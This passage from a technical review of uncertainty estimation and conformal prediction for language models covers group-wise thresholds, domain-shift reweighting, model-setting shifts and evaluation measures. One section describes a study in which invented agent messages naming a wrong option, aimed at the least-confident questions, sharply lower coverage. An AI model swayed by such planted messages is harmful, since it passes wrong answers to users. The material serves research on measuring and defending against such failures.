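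The main drawback of separate thresholds is that each group needs its own labelled data. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing pupils' misconceptions in algebra, requires α to be greater than 1/(n + 1) for a group with n labelled examples, which means at least ten examples per group for a 90% target and 20 for 95%. Thresholds based on so few examples are unreliable. Group sizes in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) ranged from 32 to 355. At a 90% target, the long-run coverage of a threshold set from 32 examples typically differs from its expected value by about 5 points, compared with 1.6 points for 355 examples. Mariya used a quarter of the questions for calibration, which would leave about 32 for surgery in Arabic. A separate threshold for that group would correct the 12-point shortfall on average, but coverage with any single threshold could still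 miss the target by 5 points or more.

Limiting the error rate requires even more data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, a user needs at least 29 accepted answers, all of them correct. To show this for five groups at once, the user needs at least 44 in each group, again all correct.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of this kind on three small models. When the mix of groups changed, using a single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. The paper's method sets thresholds for broad groups and for smaller groups within them, such as one subject at one level of difficulty, and tries the most specific threshold first. On ARC-Challenge, it kept Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions answered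 fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B answered no questions with this method.

Guaranteeing coverage within groups also requires someone to define the groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) avoids this by learning a threshold that varies with features of the prompt, much as Rubashevskii and colleagues do for claim filtering.

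### Reweighting calibration questions for a new subject

Separate thresholds require labelled questions from every group. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a user has labelled questions on one subject but only unlabelled ones on another. The method gives more weight to the labelled calibration questions that most resemble those on the new subject.

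An embedding model first turns each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier then learns to tell the two subjects apart and estimates the probability p that a question comes from the new one. Each calibration question gets

weight = p/(1 − p) × (number of calibration questions ÷ number of new questions)

The method also adds an imaginary question with an infinite nonconformity score and a weight equal to the largest of these weights. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total.

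With the 19 calibration scores from the first worked example and α = 0.1, equal weights give the ordinary threshold of 0.82. Suppose the question with the highest score, 0.94, resembles the new subject and gets a weight of 2, while the others keep a weight of 1. The total weight is then 22, including a reserve of 2, and 90% of it is 19.8. Questions with scores up to 0.82 have a combined weight of only 18, so the threshold rises to 0.94. The answer set in that example would grow from {A, B} to all four options.

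However, the threshold would also rise to 0.94 if the extra weight went to the easiest question, with a score of 0.02, because the weights of questions scoring up to 0.82 would then add up to 19, which is less than 19.8. The reserve can therefore enlarge the sets even when the new subject looks easier. The reserve's size depends on the effective number of calibration questions, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. If that number is 100, the reserve takes between 1% and 9% of the total weight, and at 9% it uses up most of a 10% error allowance.

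Lin and colleagues reused Ye and colleagues' outputs from 16 older open models on 17 MMLU subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary calibration and a 90% target, every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several models were below 90% on more than half of them. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and left far fewer pairs below the target. It also enlarged the prediction sets, though Lin and colleagues call the increase modest. They chart coverage and set size but don't tabulate the averages, so it is hard to judge how much larger the sets became for a given gain in coverage.

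They argue that the method does more than enlarge the sets, because coverage rose most where it had been lowest. But a looser threshold for every pair could produce the same pattern, since a pair with 98% coverage can gain at most two points. A better test would compare reweighting with ordinary calibration at a higher coverage target, chosen so that both give the same average set size. The theory guarantees only 90% coverage minus a term that grows with the difference between the two subjects' nonconformity scores, and the user cannot measure that difference without labels.

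### Scores from the model's internal layers

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, keep the ordinary threshold procedure and change the nonconformity score. They sample several answers to each question and measure how much the question raises the probability of each answer at every layer of the model. To do this, they convert the layer's internal vector into token probabilities, once with the question in the prompt and once without:

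information at a layer = (average of −ln p without the question) − (average of −ln p with the question)

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.1 without the question and 0.4 with it, the information is ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39. Wang and colleagues sum the information across layers, rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1 among the samples for each question, and average the result with the answer's share of the samples. A higher average means a lower nonconformity score.

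The new score was evaluated on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using one MMLU-Pro discipline for calibration and another for testing. Compared with SConU-Pro, an earlier conformal method, it cut the share of sets without the right answer from 14.4% to 11.9% and the average set size from 2.17 options to 1.80. A looser threshold alone cannot make sets both smaller and more often right, so this is good evidence that the new score ranked the options better.

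Even with this improvement, coverage may have remained below the target. Wang and colleagues do not state the target error rate alongside these figures, but if it was 10%, coverage of 88.1% was slightly short of 90%. They do not claim that their score restores the guarantee under such shifts. The gains were also smaller on CoQA, where the sets shrank but did not contain an acceptable answer more often. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers.

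### The same questions with different model settings

Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which makes the option probabilities more or less extreme. Operators often change these settings after calibration. The tests covered eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, four datasets and 12 combinations of settings.

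In the main example, the models answered MMLU-Pro questions with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when calibration used the 11 other combinations of quantization and temperature, and the worst of these gave 50.8%. Other combinations and datasets showed smaller losses, and coverage was sometimes above the target. The largest losses occurred at low temperatures, and quantization made them worse.

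Changing the temperature after calibration can remove the right answer from the prediction set. Suppose the option probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the second option is right. If calibration at that temperature leads the system to keep every option with a probability of at least 0.20, the set contains the right answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.72, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03. The options stay in the same order, but the right answer is now below the 0.20 threshold, so the system excludes it.

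An operator who knows the new settings can run the model on the calibration questions again and compute a new threshold. This requires no new labels, because the correct options stay the same. Salem and colleagues found that recalibration could restore their error limits after a change of prompt. If the settings may change without the operator noticing, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating for each combination of settings and using the loosest threshold. This guarantees coverage for every combination in the calibration data, but the prediction sets are larger than necessary unless the system is running with the combination that requires that threshold.

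### Wrong answers from other agents

In some systems, a model reads other models' answers before giving its own. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions they answered alone. They then showed each model the same kind of question followed by six invented messages attributed to other agents, such as "I think this answer is (B)", all naming the same wrong option.

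With a 90% target, coverage fell to 73.9% on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. In a wider test with six models and seven kinds of task, it fell to 69.8%. Messages that disagreed with each other, or that all named the right answer, did not lower coverage. Misleading messages can also make the sets look more certain. Suppose the system keeps options with a probability of at least 0.18, and a model answering alone gives the right option a probability of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.24. If the messages shift these probabilities to 0.12 and 0.80, the set shrinks from two options to only the wrong one.

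An attacker can do more damage by choosing which questions to attack. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and attacked only the 10% of questions on which this combined system was least confident. An attacker can identify these questions without knowing the answers. Coverage on them fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. The test used about 300 questions, so the figures for the attacked 10% are based on about 30.

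Reweighting does not help, because the questions have not changed, so every calibration question keeps a weight of 1. Hu and Su also tried group-wise calibration, with a separate threshold for each model.

| Model | Switched to the wrong answer | Coverage, shared threshold | Coverage, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 16% | 90.6% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 68.4% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 99.3% | 72% |
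| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 37.5% | 61% |

Llama had seemed unaffected only because the other models' scores made the shared threshold very loose. Separate thresholds made coverage more even, but the average over the four models stayed at about 74%.

Only calibration on answers given under the same pressure brought coverage back to 90.0%. It did so by enlarging the combined system's prediction sets from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. If that system acted on its own only when a set had one option, it would do so for 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under the original calibration without pressure.

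Hu and Su object that a defender would have to know in advance which questions an attacker will target. Doula and Mühlhäuser's approach suggests using the looser threshold for every question to avoid this problem. Coverage would then be at least 90% with or without the attacker's messages, but the sets would be larger even when nobody attacks. An attacker who found more persuasive messages than those in the calibration data could still push coverage below the target.

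## Comparing results across tasks and benchmarks

All the benchmarks described so far test whether a system can hold back unreliable output, but they differ in what the system holds back and how researchers measure success. The table lists the main cases.

| Benchmark or method | What the system withholds | What decides | Source of correctness labels | Main measure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
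| LM-Polygraph, whole texts | Answer | Threshold on a score | Answer key or a rating model | PRR | None |
| LM-Polygraph, biographies | Claim | Threshold on a score | GPT-4 | AUROC | None |
| Tao and colleagues, 80 models | Answer | Threshold on a score | Answer key | AUROC, ECE | None |
| AbstentionBench | Answer | The model itself | Dataset labels and a model judge | Abstention recall | None |
| LLM-Uncertainty-Bench | Options | Conformal threshold | Answer key | Set size | Coverage, on average |
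| Conformal Language Modeling | Sampled answers | Conformal thresholds | Exact match, word overlap or a labelling model | Error rate, set size | Error limit, for 95% of calibration sets |
| Conformal factuality | Claims | Conformal threshold | People or GPT-5 nano | Share of texts with no false claim | That share, on average |
| COIN | Answer | Threshold with a safety margin | Answer key or similarity to a reference | Share of correct answers kept | Error limit, for 95% of calibration sets |

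Figures from different rows, such as a set size of 2.17 and a PRR of 0.48, measure different abilities and can't be converted to a common scale. Even within one row, which of two systems looks better can depend on the choice of measure.

### Two models under eight measures

Models A and B are the two models used earlier to explain AURC. Model A got six of its ten ranked answers right. Model B is right nine times out of ten, but its confidence is random. The table gives expected values for model B, and the text below explains the measures not covered earlier.

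| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.100 | B |
| Excess AURC (lower) | 0.076 | 0.090 | A |
| Normalised AURC (lower) | 0.26 | 1 | A |
| AUROC (higher) | 0.83 | 0.50 | A |
| PRR (higher) | 0.74 | 0 | A |
| AUGRC (lower) | 0.12 | 0.05 | B |
| Cost, if abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error (lower) | 0.07 | 0.10 | A |
| Cost, if abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error (lower) | 0.14 | 0.10 | B |

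Normalised AURC places a system between a perfect ordering and a random one with the same accuracy:

normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ordering) ÷ (error rate − AURC of a perfect ordering)

For model A, normalised AURC is (0.189 − 0.113) ÷ (0.4 − 0.113) = 0.26. A perfect ordering scores 0, a random one scores 1, and anything above 1 is worse than random. When each answer is marked either right or wrong and PRR covers all rejection rates, normalised AURC equals 1 − PRR, so reporting both adds no information.

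AUROC, PRR and normalised AURC measure only how well confidence scores order the answers, while AURC and AUGRC measure the whole system, including its accuracy. A user choosing between two models needs a measure of the whole system. A researcher choosing between two confidence scores for the same answers has an easier task because accuracy is constant. AURC, excess AURC, normalised AURC and full-range PRR must then all rank the two scores in the same order. AUROC and AUGRC must also agree with each other, but they can disagree with the other four because they weight confident errors differently.

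### How much a confident error should count

AURC divides the errors at each threshold by the number of questions answered, so the risk starts at 100% if the most confident answer is wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing by the number of questions asked instead. The result, called generalised risk, is the same as the joint error in the discussion of error limits. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is the average share of all questions that receive a wrong answer as the threshold varies.

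For model A, the generalised risk over the ten steps is 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with an average of 0.14. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives 0.12, which matches the published formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Traub and colleagues object that AURC can get worse when both accuracy and AUROC improve. In a hypothetical example, two models' answers are ranked from most to least confident and marked 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Model C's marks are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and model D's are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. Model C has higher accuracy and AUROC than model D but a worse AURC.

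| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 70% | 0.667 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Model D | 60% | 0.625 | 0.269 | 0.170 |

Model C is more accurate and orders more pairs correctly, but its single confident error gives it the worse AURC. Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, where the method with lower accuracy and a worse ordering had the better AURC. A few confident errors out of several hundred errors caused this. Those images were highly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test data.

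When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence methods by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets. All six contain images, so the test does not show how often rankings of language models would change.

The extra weight on confident errors can be useful. No threshold brings model C's observed error rate below 12.5%, while model D can answer three questions without an error. An operator with a 5% limit on the error rate would therefore prefer model D, which AURC also ranks higher. An operator who plans to answer eight of the ten questions would prefer model C, which would make one error compared with model D's three. Traub and colleagues suggest computing only part of the AUGRC when some coverage levels are irrelevant, and the same idea applies to AURC and PRR.

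### Function calls, where the measures disagree

Language models increasingly act by writing function calls, commands that make other software do something, such as transfer money. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty scores can identify wrong calls before the software executes them. They used eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A program labels each call by comparing it with the correct one, so the labels do not depend on a model judge.

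The table covers sequence probability and semantic entropy, each in a general version and a version adapted to function calls. The adapted sequence probability leaves out tokens that the syntax dictates. The adapted semantic entropy treats two calls as equal if they differ only in form, such as the order of their arguments. The figures are averages over the eight models on a mixture of four tasks.

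| Score | AUROC | Normalised AURC | PRR, up to 30% rejected | PRR, up to 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Sequence probability, adapted | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The adapted sequence probability is best on all four measures, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. Plain sequence probability beats adapted semantic entropy on AUROC and, by a wide margin, on normalised AURC, but loses to it when the system rejects at most 30% of calls.

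PRR up to 30% depends on which calls are among the most uncertain 30%, while normalised AURC gives most weight to errors among the most confident calls. Semantic entropy gives the same score to every call whose ten samples all agree, which probably explains its poor normalised AURC.

An operator who will withhold only the most doubtful calls could reasonably choose adapted semantic entropy over plain sequence probability, if generating ten samples is acceptable. An operator who will execute only the safest calls should choose plain sequence probability. The difference of 0.03 in PRR is smaller than the typical standard error for a single model, about 0.05. It had the same direction in all eight test sets of answerable requests, but these sets overlap, so they are not eight independent confirmations.

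### Setting a price on errors and abstentions

A more direct approach is to choose the measure from the consequences of each outcome. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs γ, then

expected cost = answer coverage × selective risk + γ × (1 − answer coverage)

This method uses Chow's rule to score a system. At low values of γ, model A does best by giving only its first three answers, for an expected loss of 0.7γ. Model B can answer everything, for an expected loss of 0.1, or nothing, for a loss of γ. Model A therefore has the lower expected loss when γ is below one seventh, and model B does when γ is above it. The two models' AURC values do not show this crossover.

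A system's developer may not know γ, since it differs between users. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the cost over all values of γ, with a parameter n that controls the weights. It assumes that the user accepts an answer whenever its stated chance of being wrong is at most γ. If a system ranks its answers well but gives misleading probabilities, the resulting bad decisions raise its average cost but leave its AURC unchanged.

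When the number of possible answers is very large, the cost of one answer with confidence q is:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 1 − q | (1 − q) − ln(1 − q) |
| n = 1 | (1 − q)² | 1 + q² |

With n = 1, the average is the error rate plus the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the mark of 0 or 1. Setting n = 0 penalizes confident errors far more. The penalty for a wrong answer given with 99% confidence is 4.6, compared with 1.98 for n = 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

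On 455 TriviaQA questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's stated confidence and sequence probability had nearly the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025). With n = 0, however, sequence probability had a clearly lower loss (0.272, compared with 0.462 for stated confidence). It was also better calibrated and had a higher AUROC.

Estienne and colleagues call AURC's insensitivity to calibration a major flaw. This criticism is fair when people read the confidence as a probability. It matters less when an operator chooses the threshold from labelled examples, as in the conformal and confidence-bound methods, and they concede that their measure may not suit this case. Averaging over γ still requires a judgement about costs, because the choice of n determines which costs get the most weight.

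### When the labels change the ranking

All these measures take the correctness labels as given. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of uncertainty methods, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that papers often don't state their rule for correctness. Some papers require an exact match and others accept any answer with the same meaning, yet researchers report and compare the results together. Such results can differ widely, as in the two studies that gave Qwen2.5-14B error rates of 8.8% and at least 19% on TriviaQA.

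Random labelling errors distort results most when the model is accurate. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, nine right answers are marked wrong and one wrong answer is marked right. Half of the 18 answers marked wrong are then actually right. A confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.8 would have a measured AUROC of about 0.65, and a perfect score would reach only 0.74. If uncertainty estimates appear to get worse as models improve, grading errors could therefore be part of the reason.

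Systematic grading errors are worse than random ones because they can favour one confidence score over another. If the reference is "Canberra", an n-gram measure may accept that word alone but reject a full sentence that gives the same city. Sequence probability tends to fall with length, so it would seem to detect errors when it had only detected length. A judge that favours long answers would have the opposite effect, making sequence probability look worse than it is.

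A simple check is to use the number of tokens as an uncertainty score. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues did this for function calls and found an average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on the test set. The highest value came from a test set that mixed requests needing one call with requests needing several. The program that labels the calls isn't biased by length, so the longer outputs there were probably harder to get right. A model judge may be biased by length, so if one supplied the labels, a strong result for length alone would be a reason to distrust them.

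In preliminary experiments, Estienne and colleagues found that automatic labels for TriviaQA were often wrong, and they report that these errors greatly affected the ranking of systems. They therefore checked the answers to their 455 questions by hand. Hand labeling reduces the errors but limits the size of the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash got only about 29 questions wrong, so small differences between its confidence scores may be due to chance.

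The ranking of confidence scores can also depend on the cut-off for counting an answer as correct. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCQA-Eval*, had GPT-4o mini rate how well answers matched the reference, then varied the rating required for a correct answer. On QASC, a set of science questions, sequence probability ranked third of six confidence scores at a cut-off of 0.5, fifth at 0.7 and first at 0.9, although the answers and scores were the same each time.

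### Scoring answer options instead of generated answers

MCQA-Eval takes its correctness labels from the answer keys of multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't need a judge. It puts the question into a free-form prompt without listing the options, inserts one option as though the model had written it, and computes the confidence score for that option. It then repeats the process for the other options. For scores that compare sampled answers, the model generates samples as usual, and the method measures how well each option agrees with them.

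Liu, Lin and colleagues tested 12 confidence scores on four open models and five datasets. On QASC, the ranking of scores that use the model's probabilities was identical to the ranking from the judge with a cut-off of 0.9. For scores based on sampled answers, only two neighbouring places in the ranking differed. This agreement only weakly supports the method, because it holds at one cut-off and nothing shows that 0.9 is the right one. The time saving is clearer, since the judge took about two and a half hours to label the sampled answers.

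The drawback of this method is that a model may never write the options it has to score. A test author's wrong option can be easier to reject than the model's own mistakes, which are answers the model rated as plausible. The method could overstate how well a score detects those mistakes. Vashurin and colleagues raised a similar objection to measuring one model's uncertainty on text written by another.

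The share of scored answers that are right is also artificial. With eight options per question, it is 12.5% whatever the model's ability. AUROC does not depend directly on that share, but an AURC from such a test would not describe the model's performance in use. Liu, Lin and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to tests on generated answers, not a replacement.

### What an average over tasks means

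Many benchmarks summarise a confidence score by its average performance over several datasets, so the ranking of scores can depend on which datasets are included. In LM-Polygraph's results for Stable LM, sequence probability and the degree matrix had almost the same average PRR on MMLU, TriviaQA and CoQA (0.453 and 0.450), although sequence probability was far ahead on MMLU and the degree matrix was ahead on the other two. Adding the news summaries of XSum lowers the average to 0.32 for sequence probability and 0.41 for the degree matrix.

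An average across tasks is useful to someone whose work resembles that mix of tasks. Other users need to know which tasks resemble theirs, and the function-calling study suggests one way to tell. The models' tokens in that study had an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 on Natural Questions, and their samples fell into fewer distinct groups (3.4 compared with 6.4). When there are few ways to write a correct answer, sampling adds less information beyond sequence probability, as on MMLU.

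The choice of measure also affects how much each task influences an average. For the maximum-probability baseline of Eusebi and colleagues, AURC (multiplied by 100) was 3.5 on CosmosQA and 34.2 on HaluSum. Reducing each by a tenth would lower the sum by 0.35 for CosmosQA and 3.4 for HaluSum, so hard tasks dominate an average AURC. PRR and normalised AURC put tasks on a common scale, but a dataset with only a few errors then counts as much as one with thousands.

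Averaging AUROC over separate tasks can also misrepresent the performance of a system that uses one threshold for all of them. The table shows two invented cases, each with two tasks of ten answers.

| Confidence in task 1 | Confidence in task 2 | AUROC within each task | AUROC of the pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five right at 0.95, five wrong at 0.85 | Five right at 0.75, five wrong at 0.65 | 1 | 0.75 |
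| Nine right and one wrong, all at 0.9 | One right and nine wrong, all at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

In the top row, the score perfectly separates right from wrong answers within each task, but it ranks wrong answers to task 1 above right answers to task 2. In the bottom row, the score only identifies the harder task. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues therefore tested mixtures of their tasks as well as each task alone. The results were similar, but confirming this for another benchmark requires testing mixtures of its tasks too.

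### Which comparisons are sound

The safest way to compare confidence scores is to test them on the same answers with the same labels. Estienne and colleagues argue that comparing AUROC between systems with different answers is like comparing it on two different datasets, because one system's errors may be easier to spot. The same problem affects any ranking of models by AUROC or ECE, including Tao and colleagues' comparison of 80 models. Such rankings describe how each model behaves, but do not show which has the best method of estimating confidence.

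Differences in prompts also make uncertainty methods hard to compare. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automatic marking of students' work, uses standard prompt templates for this reason. Different prompts can also change the answers, as they did in the LM-Polygraph tests.

When the answers must differ, as in a choice between two models, a sound comparison covers the whole system and can use either the expected cost at a stated γ or the selective risk at equal answer coverage. Prediction sets can be compared by their size at equal conformal coverage, but the published averages of LLM-Uncertainty-Bench do not provide this. Claim filters can be compared by the share of true claims they keep at equal factuality, with empty answers treated the same way.

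Differences between scores also need confidence intervals. In the function-calling study, the AUROC of a single model typically had a standard error of about 0.065 on a set of 200 requests and 0.025 on the mixture of about 1,000. A gap of 0.03 between two scores is therefore hard to interpret on the smaller set. Computing the difference separately for each model is more precise, because both scores are then measured on the same requests. On the mixture, adapting sequence probability raised its average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.78, but the median difference across the eight models was zero. The higher average came from a minority of the models, so the gain may not carry over to other models.
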